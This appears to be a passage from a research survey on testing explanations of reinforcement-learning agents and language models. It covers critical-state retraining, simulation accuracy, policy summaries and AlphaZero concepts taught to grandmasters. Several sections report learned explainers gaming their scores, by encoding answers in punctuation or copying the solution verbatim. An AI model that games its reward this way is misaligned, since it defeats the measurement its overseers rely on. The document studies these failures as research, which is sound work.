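For the robots, choosing critical states instead of random ones accounts for only 6% to 14% of the improvement, and most of the rest would have come from training for longer. In Hopper, the two kinds of state led to average rewards 15 points apart, with standard deviations of 21 and 39. In the applications, the explanation accounts for more than half of the improvement. In driving, for instance, the average reward was 17.0 with critical states and 11.7 with random ones, and the standard deviations were below 2. The explanation's contribution evidently depends on the task, so a single average over all eight tasks would be misleading.

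Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the critical states really mattered to the agent. They chose the stretch of an episode with the highest importance scores, made the agent act at random there, let it finish normally and measured the change in reward. The fidelity score is

log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

where d is the average change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, and l / L is the share of the episode that the stretch takes up. If randomising 10% of the steps causes half of the largest possible change, the score is log 5, or about 1.6 with natural logarithms. A stretch that caused only its proportional 10% would score 0.

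Over 500 episodes per task, the masks from StateMask and RICE had similar fidelity scores, and both beat random selection on every task. They also led to similar rewards after retraining. So the explanations that did better on the fidelity test were also more useful, which is rare evidence that fidelity and usefulness can go together. The evidence is coarse because the main comparison has only two nearly equal methods and random selection. The test also favours the masks, because both their training and the test randomise actions. It measures which moments matter to the reward, not how the agent's network makes its decisions.

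The malware task shows why an agent must be tested without the help it received in training. Cheng and colleagues took an agent that evaded the detector in 33.8% of attempts and retrained it only from critical states. It then succeeded in 50.8% of attempts when tested from those states, but in 36.2% from the normal starting point, less than the 38.8% achieved by ordinary further training. Mixing critical and normal starts in training raised the result to 58.4%, and adding the bonus for unfamiliar states raised it to 68.2%.

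Inspecting the explanation helped even more in this task. The agent often repeated an action and received similar rewards each time, but the mask marked only the first repetition as important. This prompted the researchers to examine how the task calculated rewards, where they found two problems that a learning curve would not have revealed: the calculation compared each new state with the initial one instead of the previous one, and many intermediate rewards were close to zero. After they fixed both, a newly trained agent succeeded in 72.0% of attempts, compared with 42.2% under the old rewards and 57.5% after retraining with RICE in the main experiment.

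RICE fails when the original agent is too weak. In mountain car, an agent trained for a million steps still tended to stay near its starting point. Its critical states were all in the same small region, and retraining from them was no better than using the bonus for unfamiliar states alone. An accurate explanation of a poor agent was of little use here, as with the early lists in the grid worlds.

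### Decisions that matter and decisions worth learning

A state can be critical even though the agent has nothing left to learn there, so an explanation can identify critical states very well and still barely help the agent learn. In StateMask's tests, Cheng and colleagues disrupted a Pong agent at the 10% of steps that the mask rated most important, and its winning rate fell by 84.9 percentage points. Retraining the agent from the critical steps raised the rate by only 1.9 points. The agent must have been winning at least 84.9% of its games beforehand, so it had at most about 15 points to gain. In the other games, too, retraining added less than 2.5 points.

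For the same reason, *RICE* suggests filtering out critical states where the agent already acts well. Later work on language-model agents uses similar ideas. *Critical-State RL* (2026) trains an agent only at decisions where, among other requirements, some action does better than the agent's usual behaviour and the agent's own attempts vary in quality. Shen and colleagues train their agents only on actions in critical states, which they identify by finding states where the agent is undecided between several actions.

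A list that helps a new learner may therefore not help the agent that produced it, so a speed-up in one doesn't predict a speed-up in the other. For example, a beginner on the board needs to learn about the wall, but the trained agent would learn nothing from practising there.

Other successors add further sources of help, which makes the effect of the explanation harder to isolate. Maliha and Hougen (2025), in *MAGIC-MASK*, extend StateMask to groups of agents that share which states they have already tested, so that each can explore elsewhere. They report higher final rewards than four other explanation methods in all four games of their main comparison. But the gain could come from better explanations or from better-coordinated exploration, which might help even if the agents shared only a record of where they had been, without any explanations. Another reason for caution is that several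 scores for the rival methods are identical across very different games. For example, StateMask has an agreement score of 0.78 in Pong, Connect 4, a card game and a driving task.

*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a language model to read the record of a lost Pong game, pick out the critical states and recommend which actions to reward. The instructions to the language model already describe which moments are unimportant and give an example of where the paddle must be to catch the ball. If the agent improves, part of the gain may come from what people wrote in those instructions. A control could reward the agent based on the instructions alone, without any analysis of its games.

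The explainer can also be trained directly on how much it helps. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), a language model receives a question and its solution and writes an explanation for a student model. Its reward rises with the probability that the student assigns to the correct solution after reading the explanation. This reward alone would also favour text that makes the answer more likely without showing how to reach it. A further term therefore penalises steps to which the student assigns low probability given only the question and the explanation so far.

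## Testing whether the receiver can predict the sender

The experiments so far scored receivers on how well they performed the task. An experimenter can instead score a receiver on how often it correctly predicts what the sender would do, including the sender's mistakes. An accurate explanation of a bad sender can then get a perfect score. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training language models to explain themselves, gives the example of a model that refuses all requests that contain the word "bomb" and no others. That is a poor policy, but anyone who knows the rule can predict every refusal.

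Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call this score simulation accuracy. Measured on m test cases, it is

A = (1/m) Σ 1[ R(xᵢ) = S(xᵢ) ]

Here x₁ to x_m are cases the receiver has not seen before, S(x) is the sender's choice, and R(x) is the receiver's prediction of that choice. The bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't include the correct answer to the task.

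Suppose a half-trained sender on the ten-by-ten board goes right in columns 1 to 6 and up in column 7, so it walks through the wall. The experimenter asks two receivers to predict its move on each of the 28 squares in columns 1 to 7 and rows 1 to 4. One receiver gets a rule from the route-planning program, which has no information about the sender. The other gets an accurate description of the sender.

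| Rule | Return for following it | Simulation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Route planner's: go up if the column is 3 or higher and the row is below 5, otherwise go right | 0.50 | 43% |
| Accurate: go right until column 7, then up | −0.50 | 100% |

The rules rank in opposite orders under the two targets. Without an explanation, a receiver that had noticed the sender's habit and always guessed "right" would match the sender on 24 squares, or 86%. Compared with that guess, the accurate rule raises accuracy by 14 percentage points and the route planner's rule lowers it by 43. For this reason, Pruthi and colleagues judge an explanation by the difference between the receiver's accuracy with it and without it.

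### Withholding the explanation at the test

Their experiments used text instead of actions. The sender, which they call the teacher, was a neural network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the explanation of each answer was a set of marked words. The receiver, or student, was a second network that had to predict the sender's answers.

The main danger in such a test is leakage, where an explanation gives away the answer and the receiver scores well without learning. Suppose the explanation marks the first few words of a review when the sender's answer is positive and the next few when it is negative. A receiver that sees the marks during the test can predict every answer without having learned how the sender classifies reviews. A faithful explanation can also leak, as in "At column 3, row 1, go up", which contains the answer for that square.

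Pruthi and colleagues prevent this by giving explanations only in training. The receiver trains on reviews, the sender's answers and the marked words, then predicts the answers for new reviews from the text alone. The code of opening words is useless for the new reviews because they have no marks to decode. Pruthi and colleagues compare this to applying to graduate school, where an applicant studies past applications with the committee's decisions and reasons, then guesses the decision on a new application without seeing any reasons.

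A receiver could still copy the sender's weights if the explanation contained them. Pruthi and colleagues therefore restricted explanations to marked words, which people can read, and used several receivers with different architectures.

The receivers learned from the marks in one of two ways. Attention regularization penalises a receiver when the weight its network gives to each word (its attention) differs from the marks. Multitask learning trains a receiver to predict both the sender's answer and the marked words.

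Pruthi and colleagues first tested the design on explanations that should be good, the words people had highlighted as reasons to see or avoid a film. Attention regularization raised the receiver's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 reviews, and from 81.1% to 84.0% with 1,200. Multitask learning gave no benefit with 600 reviews and a gain of 1.4 points with 1,200. They then removed highlights at random. The receivers' accuracy tended to fall as more highlights were removed (correlation −0.72), so the score does respond to at least a crude kind of explanation quality.

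### Seven methods and three baselines

The main experiment compared seven automatic ways of choosing the most important 10% of the words in a review. Several are text versions of the saliency methods that researchers have tested by scrambling a network's weights. The table gives the accuracy of one receiver trained on 2,000 reviews with attention regularization. The last column averages the paper's ranks over seven combinations of receiver and learning method, where 1 is the best of the ten conditions.

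| Explanation | How it chooses words | Simulation accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | By the weight the sender's network gives each word | 95.2% | 1.4 |
| Integrated gradients | By gradients added up between a reference input and the review | 93.6% | 2.5 |
| Layer conductance | By a related calculation for one layer inside the network | 93.5% | 3.2 |
| DeepLIFT | By each word's contribution compared with a reference input | 93.4% | 5.3 |
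| LIME | By fitting a simple model to altered copies of the review | 92.6% | 5.7 |
| Gradient norm | By the size of the gradient | 92.4% | 5.9 |
| Gradient times input | By the gradient multiplied by the word's representation | 92.2% | 6.3 |
| Random words | At random | 92.4% | 7.4 |
| None | | 92.6% | 8.1 |
| Label code | First 10% of words for positive, next 10% for negative | 88.3% | 9.2 |

Attention also did well with a receiver that had no attention mechanism and learned by multitask training. This suggests that its success wasn't due only to attention regularization, which may favor attention by copying it so directly.

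The label code would get a perfect score in a test that showed explanations to the receiver. Here it came last on average, as intended, but it did surprisingly well in one case. A simple recurrent network with 4,000 reviews reached 71.1% without explanations, 75.8% with random words and 77.4% with the label code. The label code's score was higher than those of four of the seven real methods. The paper doesn't mark the gains from the two fake explanations as statistically significant, and they mostly disappeared with 8,000 reviews. Even so, a real method should have to beat random words as well as no explanations, since a receiver may benefit a little from having anything extra to predict.

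The ranking depended partly on the receiver. Pruthi and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Over all 21 pairs of receiver and learning method, the correlation averaged 0.52, which means that, ignoring ties, two set-ups put about 76% of the pairs of methods in the same order. The least similar set-ups had a correlation of 0.28 and agreed on the order of about 64% of pairs. When only settings such as the learning rate and network size changed, the average was 0.95, so the choice of architecture and learning method mattered much more than these settings. Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over diverse receivers. By that standard, the A2C agents of 2022 were a narrow sample, because they closely resembled their sender.

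The top-ranked method also changed with the kind of test. Two common measures record how the sender's output changes after deleting the marked words or keeping only those words. LIME ranked first on both. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to LIME's use of altered sentences, which resemble the inputs to those measures. The rank correlation between the two measures and simulation accuracy averaged 0.39.

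In a second task, answering questions about a passage, explanations raised the receiver's score by 7.9 points with 250 examples and by 2.9 points with 4,000. The benefit disappeared with 16,000. A receiver that sees enough of the sender's behaviour can work out the pattern without explanations, so the result depends on when the experimenter measures it, as with learning curves.

### Thirty people in the receiver's place

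Pruthi and colleagues also ran the test with 30 crowdworkers. Each saw 40 reviews with the sender's answers and marked words, then predicted its answers on 20 new reviews without marks. The sender was right about 93.5% of the time, so a worker who ignored it and just judged the reviews would have scored very well. To prevent this, the researchers picked reviews so that the sender was wrong on half of them.

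Average accuracy was 68% for people who had seen LIME's words, 69% for attention and 75% for random words. None of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.35 for random words against LIME, 0.14 for random words against attention and 0.87 for LIME against attention).

The study was too small to settle much. Even if every participant had a true accuracy of 70%, scores on 20 reviews would have a standard deviation of about 10 points from luck alone. By the sample-size formula for learning speed, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect with ten people per group was about 13 points. Attention improved most of the machine receivers by less than 3 points. There was also no group without explanations, so the study can't show whether random words helped, did nothing or did less harm than the other explanations. It is still a reason not to assume that a ranking from machine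 receivers holds for people.

### Rebuilding a policy from a summary

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) used this kind of test in reinforcement learning. The explanation is a summary, a small set of states with the sender's action in each. The receiver rebuilds the whole policy from the summary and is scored on the share of the other states in which the rebuilt policy chooses the sender's action.

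They compared two receivers. One used imitation learning, which assumes that the sender takes similar actions in similar states. The other used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards that would explain the sender's actions and then plans to maximize those rewards. Suppose both receive the pruned list from the board with the wall: "A, right", "B, up" and "C, right". At column 8, row 5, just past the goal, the nearest entry is C, so the imitation learner predicts "right". The inverse reinforcement learner correctly predicts "left" if it has inferred that the sender wants to reach the goal.

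Each kind of receiver also leads to a different way of choosing the summary. For imitation, Lage and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly adds the state that most reduces the receiver's errors in other states. For inverse reinforcement learning, it picks short stretches of behaviour that together determine the rewards. They tested every combination of summary method and receiver on a grid of coloured tiles, a small Pac-Man game and a simulated HIV treatment task, in which the agent decides whether to give each of two drugs based on six blood measurements.

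The table shows the results for the summaries they later gave to people. The first figure is for the nine states people had to predict, and the figure in brackets is for all states outside the summary.

| Task | Summary made for | Rebuilt by imitation | Rebuilt by inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Imitation | 67% (89%) | 33% (44%) |
| HIV treatment | Inverse reinforcement learning | 33% (76%) | 78% (91%) |
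| Grid world | Imitation | 78% (63%) | 22% (20%) |
| Grid world | Inverse reinforcement learning | 11% (24%) | 100% (91%) |

The same grid-world summary allowed one receiver to predict all nine actions and the other only one, when guessing would get 20% right. Simulation accuracy therefore measures how well an explanation suits a receiver, and a low score may mean only that the two don't match. Lage and colleagues chose these summaries and test states to show a clear contrast, so the example exaggerates the difference between receivers. Over all HIV states, imitation still reached 76% with the summary chosen for the other receiver. In Pac-Man, inverse reinforcement learning did about as well with either summary.

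They also measured how much the rebuilt policy's total reward differed from the sender's. In the HIV task, one mismatched pair predicted the actions poorly but came close to the sender's total reward. Simulation accuracy doesn't show this because it counts every disagreement equally. On the start square of the board, for example, a receiver that predicts "up" when the sender goes right is marked wrong even though the difference has no consequences.

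Then 147 people took the receiver's place. Each saw one summary and predicted nine actions.

| Task | Summary made for imitation | Summary made for inverse reinforcement learning | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Grid world | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The difference was significant in the HIV task (p < 0.001) but not in the grid world (p = 0.24). Participants' descriptions of their reasoning suggest why. In the HIV task, 78% said they had looked for similar cases in the summary, and only one person described reasoning about what the treatment was for. In the grid world, 15% described imitation and 27% described working out the agent's goal. Those who worked out the goal averaged 0.66, compared with 0.27 for those who imitated, but they did no better with the summary made for their approach.

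People also used information that neither algorithm did. Some thought the grid-world agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it navigated only by tile colour. To choose a summary for people, an experimenter therefore needs to know which features they will notice as well as how they will reason.

A similar test could separate lists that look equally good on visual inspection, such as the pruned list and the arbitrary list of steps 1, 6 and 9 from the good route. Suppose a receiver predicts each move by copying the nearest entry in its list. It gets all ten moves on the route right with the pruned list, but only eight with the arbitrary list, missing the two turns at column 3, row 1 and column 3, row 5. Three of those eight moves are for squares already in the arbitrary list, so the receiver gets only five of the seven new squares right.

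Blakeman and Mareschal did not test whether the receiver can predict the sender. The test would also need a group of receivers given a different sender's list. If this group predicted the first sender as well as receivers given the first sender's own list, the list would mostly describe the board.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) assesses interpretability without receivers. It converts neural-network policies into simpler ones, rewrites them in a common language and uses proxies to estimate how easily a person could work out a policy's actions by reading it. This makes large comparisons easier, but the proxies still need to be checked against people's actual predictions.

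### Receivers that already know the task

Large language models have made these tests easy to automate, since they can read examples and explanations in a prompt and then make predictions without further training. But a language model often already knows the task. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a biography. The classifier had got half the test cases wrong, so a receiver that always gave the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, receivers scored above 70% when given only the class names, without examples or explanations, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Explanations added little, and with one of the four language models the pattern of small gains reversed.

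One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 0", so that the receiver has to learn what each label means. Poché and colleagues found that this creates a new kind of leakage. An explanation they wrote that only named the class, for example by pairing "Class 0" with the word "surgeon", beat every genuine method. Withholding explanations from the test cases did not prevent this, because a receiver that had learned what the labels meant could classify the new texts itself. Poché and colleagues recommend including a deliberately leaky explanation as a baseline, using several language models, and testing on many cases where the sender is wrong.

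Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared a receiver that reads an explanation with one that trains on it. The senders were language models that answered questions about a passage. In the first test, a larger model acted as judge. It saw a question, the sender's answer and usually an explanation, then predicted the sender's answer to another question about the same passage. In the second, a smaller model trained on the sender's answers and explanations, then made its predictions without seeing an explanation. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, for two of the three senders.

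| Explanation | Llama, judge | Llama, trained receiver | Mistral, judge | Mistral, trained receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence of the passage | 16.9 | −1.0 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Reason written after the answer | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 3.3 |

Quoting the most influential sentence helped the judge a great deal but didn't help the trained receivers learn. One likely reason is that the trained receivers could read the passage, while the judge's prompts, as printed in the paper, don't include it. A quoted sentence may therefore have helped the judge mainly by supplying facts. Random sentences also raised its score for Llama, by 4.5 points. The gain also depended on which model was the judge, since with a different one the most influential sentence raised the score for Llama by 3.9 points instead of 16.9.

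Hong and Roth also gave the judge one sender's step-by-step reasoning and asked it to predict another sender. The judge's predictions improved at least 79% as much as they did with the second sender's own reasoning, so most of what it learned was about the passage and the question rather than the particular sender. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that, across seven domains, predictions were better with models' explanations of themselves than without them, and that the models' privileged knowledge of themselves gave these explanations an advantage.

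In a more demanding test, the receiver predicts whether the sender would behave differently if its input changed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a large set of such prediction questions from the behaviour of language models. For example, one model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30. A good explanation of the error should enable a receiver to predict this drop.

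Karvonen and colleagues gave receivers access to three tools that describe a model's internal activity. None improved predictions over reading the conversation alone, and this held for two senders and for receivers from three model families. The tools usually picked up both the feature in question and the behaviour but almost never connected them. One tool's output stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. A key-decision list also leaves out this causal link.

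### Training explanations to raise the score

A program can also learn to produce explanations that raise a score of how much they help the receiver. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) does this with Pruthi and colleagues' test. The explainer combines the sender's attention heads, the separate parts of the network that each assign weights to words, and learns how much each head should count. The sender doesn't change during training, which alternates between two steps. First, the receiver learns to match the sender's answers and explanations. Then the explainer adjusts how much each head counts to reduce the receiver's errors on other cases, where the receiver has no explanations.

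On film reviews, receivers with these explanations matched the sender in 91.5% of cases after training on 500 reviews. Receivers without explanations reached 81.7% with 500 reviews and 84.8% with 2,000, so adding explanations improved agreement more than quadrupling the data did. On images, explanations helped less, raising agreement from 81.2% to 83.1% with the fewest examples and from 85.2% to 86.0% with the most. Each figure is the median of five receivers.

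The results again depended heavily on the set-up. Integrated gradients came second in Pruthi and colleagues' ranking. Fernandes and colleagues used the same collection of reviews with a different sender and receiver, and found that receivers given integrated gradients did worse than receivers given no explanation at 1,000 and 2,000 reviews.

The learned explanations also looked better to people, although training did not reward this. They scored 0.73 for agreement with words that people had marked in film reviews, against 0.68 for the best fixed method, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three volunteers ranked them first for images. The learned explanations were therefore both more useful and more plausible, but neither result establishes that they are faithful, and Fernandes and colleagues warn against judging an explanation by simulation accuracy alone.

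Leakage is more serious when a program optimises the score, because the program will find a code for the answer without anyone planning it. Fernandes and colleagues describe an earlier explainer trained with a receiver that was given its explanations at the test. This explainer sometimes learned to signal the answer by marking only punctuation or very common words. Withholding explanations during scoring removes the reward for such a code.

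Researchers have since applied the idea to the reasoning that language models write before answering. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewards reasoning that lets a second model predict the first model's answer to an altered question. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a method from that work gained 35 percentage points in tests with a hint planted in the question, but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. A receiver may learn to predict how one kind of influence affects the sender but miss the effects of most others.

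Training can also reward an explanation for improving the receiver's own performance. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* trains teacher models this way, which Sakana AI, the company that developed them, describes as learning to teach instead of learning to solve. The teacher already has the solution, so its explanation doesn't describe how it solved the problem, and the students' results can't show whether the explanation is faithful.

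Training on explanations from a teacher of the same size raised a student model's average score on three mathematics and science benchmarks from 39.2% to 49.5%. Training on edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model almost 100 times as large, raised it to 46.6%. Explanations with higher rewards also tended to be more useful for training. When the researchers sorted explanations into 16 sets by reward and trained a student on each, the correlation between the sets' reward rank and the students' scores was over 0.89.

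When the researchers removed the reward's penalty for steps the student would find improbable, the teacher learned to repeat the solution word for word. This got a high reward because the student was given the explanation when the reward was calculated. Students trained on these explanations averaged 34.1% on new problems, worse than with no teaching. When the reward was based only on averages over all the words, and not also on the worst ones, the teacher padded its explanations with repetition, which diluted the penalty for difficult steps. Its students averaged 47.4%.

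## When the receivers are people

Almost all the learning gains described so far were made by programs. If such gains predicted what people learn, researchers could test explanations on programs and recruit people only for the most promising ones. The small human tests in the previous section are not encouraging. Pruthi and colleagues' crowdworkers did no better with the words that ranked first for machine receivers than with random words, and some people in Lage and colleagues' study relied on cues that neither algorithm used.

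A person and a program often face different tasks. Someone who can see the wall and the goal on the ten-by-ten board will walk round the wall at the first attempt, with or without the list of key decisions, so the list gives no speed-up. If the experimenter hides the board and shows only the column, the row and a running score, the list becomes useful again.

Memory also limits which explanations people can use. Blakeman and Mareschal's receivers compare their state with every entry in the list at every step. A person can remember "go over the top of the wall", but could hardly use a mountain car entry such as "at position −0.52 and velocity 0.031, push with force −0.4". The grid-world receivers also needed about 250 episodes to solve the task, and few people would complete that many. However, a person who already knows a subject may learn something from four good examples, which is too few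 for most networks.

### Chess concepts taught to a program and to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for ideas that people lack. They checked that a weaker program could learn these ideas, then taught them to four grandmasters.

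AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that plays out possible continuations. For each position, the search produces a preferred continuation and others that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a vector v, a set of weights on the network's internal activations, and find it by solving

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t

z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and the lower-rated continuation, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Minimizing this sum keeps most of the weights at zero. The vector represents something, such as piece activity, that AlphaZero's plan has at least as much of as the alternative throughout. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Any other position where the same inequality holds is a prototype, an example of the concept.

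Many vectors found this way are of no use for teaching. Some describe ideas that players already know, and others fit only a single position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training, as a student. They measured how often it agreed with the finished program:

overlap = (1/n) Σ 1[ student's top move in xᵢ = AlphaZero's top move in xᵢ ]

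This is the same measure as simulation accuracy, with x₁ to x_n as the test positions. For each concept, the student was the latest saved version with an overlap below 0.2, so it could play chess but rarely found the moves the concept required. The student then trained on some of the prototypes to bring its move probabilities closer to AlphaZero's, and the overlap was measured again on prototypes it had not seen. With 50 such positions, for example, a student might match nine of AlphaZero's moves before training and 27 after it, raising the overlap from 0.18 to 0.54.

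Any lessons from a much stronger player might help, so Schut and colleagues trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, also paired with AlphaZero's choices. These students improved significantly less than those taught with prototypes. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes took a student to a level that would have required between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play. This large speed-up doesn't count the computation used to train AlphaZero.

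However, the students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions did, so the prototypes may have been better chess lessons in general. Teaching students one concept and testing them on another would show how much of the gain was specific to the concept.

The teachability step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, leaving 24 of every 1,000. The paper links this figure to the rule for choosing the student, so it is unclear how many candidates failed because the student could not learn them. A further test compared how well each concept vector could be rebuilt from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. It kept only the concepts that could be rebuilt better from AlphaZero's games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts and left about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

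The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
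|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which corresponds to 7 of 16. The journal version still lists a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits the older figure.

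All four grandmasters improved, but each puzzle was worth 6 to 8 points, and the fourth improved by only one puzzle. They were also given different puzzles before and after. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random, which is fair on average, but four puzzles per concept are too few to even out differences in difficulty.

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but thirteen whole-number changes that add up to 11, with eight above zero and two below, have a standard error of at least 0.30. The average gain is therefore less than three standard errors from zero, whereas the reported figures imply seven. This is still some evidence of learning, but much weaker than it first appears.

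The study also had no human control group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might learn only to distrust the obvious move and look for something strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible because they search for unusual ideas anyway. The control for general learning used with the machine students would have worked here too. Other grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions before attempting the final puzzles.

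The grandmasters' comments are qualitative evidence. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which tempts Black to push a pawn, and then retreated to the natural square. The pawn move weakens Black's king so much that White can later sacrifice the queen and stand better, whereas the sacrifice loses without the pawn move. On another puzzle for this concept, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's idea useful but "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

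Comments like these are a form of visual inspection by expert viewers. They can reveal whether a player understands a plan, which a count of matching moves can't. But the grandmasters knew the moves came from a program stronger than they were, so they had good reason to look for merit in them. Schut and colleagues also concede that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common, so the grandmasters may have admired each plan without learning the concept that supposedly connects the two.

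The experiment can't show whether a machine student's progress predicts a person's, because the grandmasters studied only concepts that had already passed the machine test. If they had also studied 13 concepts that the machine student failed to learn, and had improved on eight of those as well, the researchers would have learned nothing about people from the machine test.

The machine student was also an unusually favourable receiver because it was a younger version of its teacher. It had the same kind of network and the same training, so it probably represented positions in a similar way, whereas people may not. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers,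 but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. If AlphaZero is similar, a lesson drawn from its late layers, where Schut and colleagues looked, may suit another copy of AlphaZero much better than it suits a grandmaster.

### Tasks that require an explanation

Most studies of explanations for people have far more than four participants, but many measure only how satisfied participants say they are. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure actionability, an explanation's ability to change what people do. They propose tasks in which people look for faults in an agent or work with one.

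| The person's task | Score | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | Accuracy | May be easy to guess, and reveals little about long episodes |
| Pick the agent's goal from a list | Accuracy | The experimenter has to train an agent for each goal |
| Predict the agent's next sub-goal | Accuracy | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Find a change to the state that would alter the action | Whether the action changes, and how small the change is | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computation |
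| Complete a task with the agent | Team's score | A team may do well without any explanation |
| Avoid getting in each other's way | Number of conflicts | Hard to measure |

They also suggest timing people in both situations, which is easy but gives noisy results. They would keep questions about satisfaction as a supplement.

Each task favours certain explanations. In next-action prediction, a list of key decisions can leak answers if people can still see it. Goal prediction avoids this problem as long as the explanation doesn't name the goal.

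*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tries out the goal task (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning). Towers (2025) describes the design in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*. A hundred people saw explanations of agents that each played Ms. Pacman with one of four goals, and had to identify each agent's goal. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

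The best explanation showed videos of similar decisions from the agent's past, and people who saw it chose the right goal 53.0% of the time. A written summary of the rewards the agent expected came second with 34.9%. Both were designed to explain what would follow from the agent's action. People who saw a saliency map consistently mistook the agent's goal for another one. That is worse than being confused, since someone who is confused may check. None of the explanations worked equally well for every goal, so a test with a single goal could have ranked them differently.

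Even with the best explanation, people chose wrongly among four options almost half the time. The ranking agrees with Huber and colleagues' result that well-chosen moments of play help people more than saliency maps do. *xSRL* (2024), which tested explanations of safe and unsafe navigating agents on 270 people, also found that broader explanations helped more. People scored 60.4% and 73.7% on its two accuracy measures with an explanation of the agent's overall policy, and 48.1% and 68.9% with explanations of single decisions.

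Other researchers have also used fault-finding as a test. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not, and asked them to identify what had caused an agent to fail. It has separate hypotheses about accuracy, satisfaction, trust and mental effort, so an explanation that people like isn't mistaken for one that helps them.

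### Numbers for programs and reasons for people

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, a paper they revised in 2025, compare explanations in words with the value estimates that machine receivers find so useful. Alongside the agent, they train a separate model for each source of reward, such as the goal or a dangerous object. Each model learns

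U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward from source c alone. Taking its absolute size turns the estimate into a measure of how strongly that source affects a state, whether it attracts or repels the agent. When a user asks why the agent didn't take another route, the system plays out both routes and compares these influences. It then puts the difference into a sentence, for example that the way down leads close to dangerous blue obstacles and that going up "feels safer".

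In their first experiment, 81 people predicted whether an agent in a small grid world would go up or down to reach its goal. Some of the coloured shapes were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. The researchers chose the dangerous shapes only after each person's first guess, so that everyone began with a wrong answer. Each person then saw one kind of explanation, or none, and made predictions in two new layouts.

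| Explanation | Both predictions right | Comments that called it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence about influences | 18 of 21 (86%) | 81% |
| Average value of each route | 14 of 21 (67%) | 48% |
| Map of the agent's values | 12 of 19 (63%) | 32% |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) | |

Only the difference between the sentences and no explanation was statistically significant. With about 20 people in each group, the study was too small to rank the explanations reliably. Values are less useful to a person than to a Q-learning agent, which can use a value of 0.70 for square B in its next correction. A person who reads that one route averages 9.84 and the other 9.66 learns which route the agent prefers but not why, so the numbers are little help when the layout changes. The sentence identifies the blue shapes as dangerous, which remains true in the next layout.

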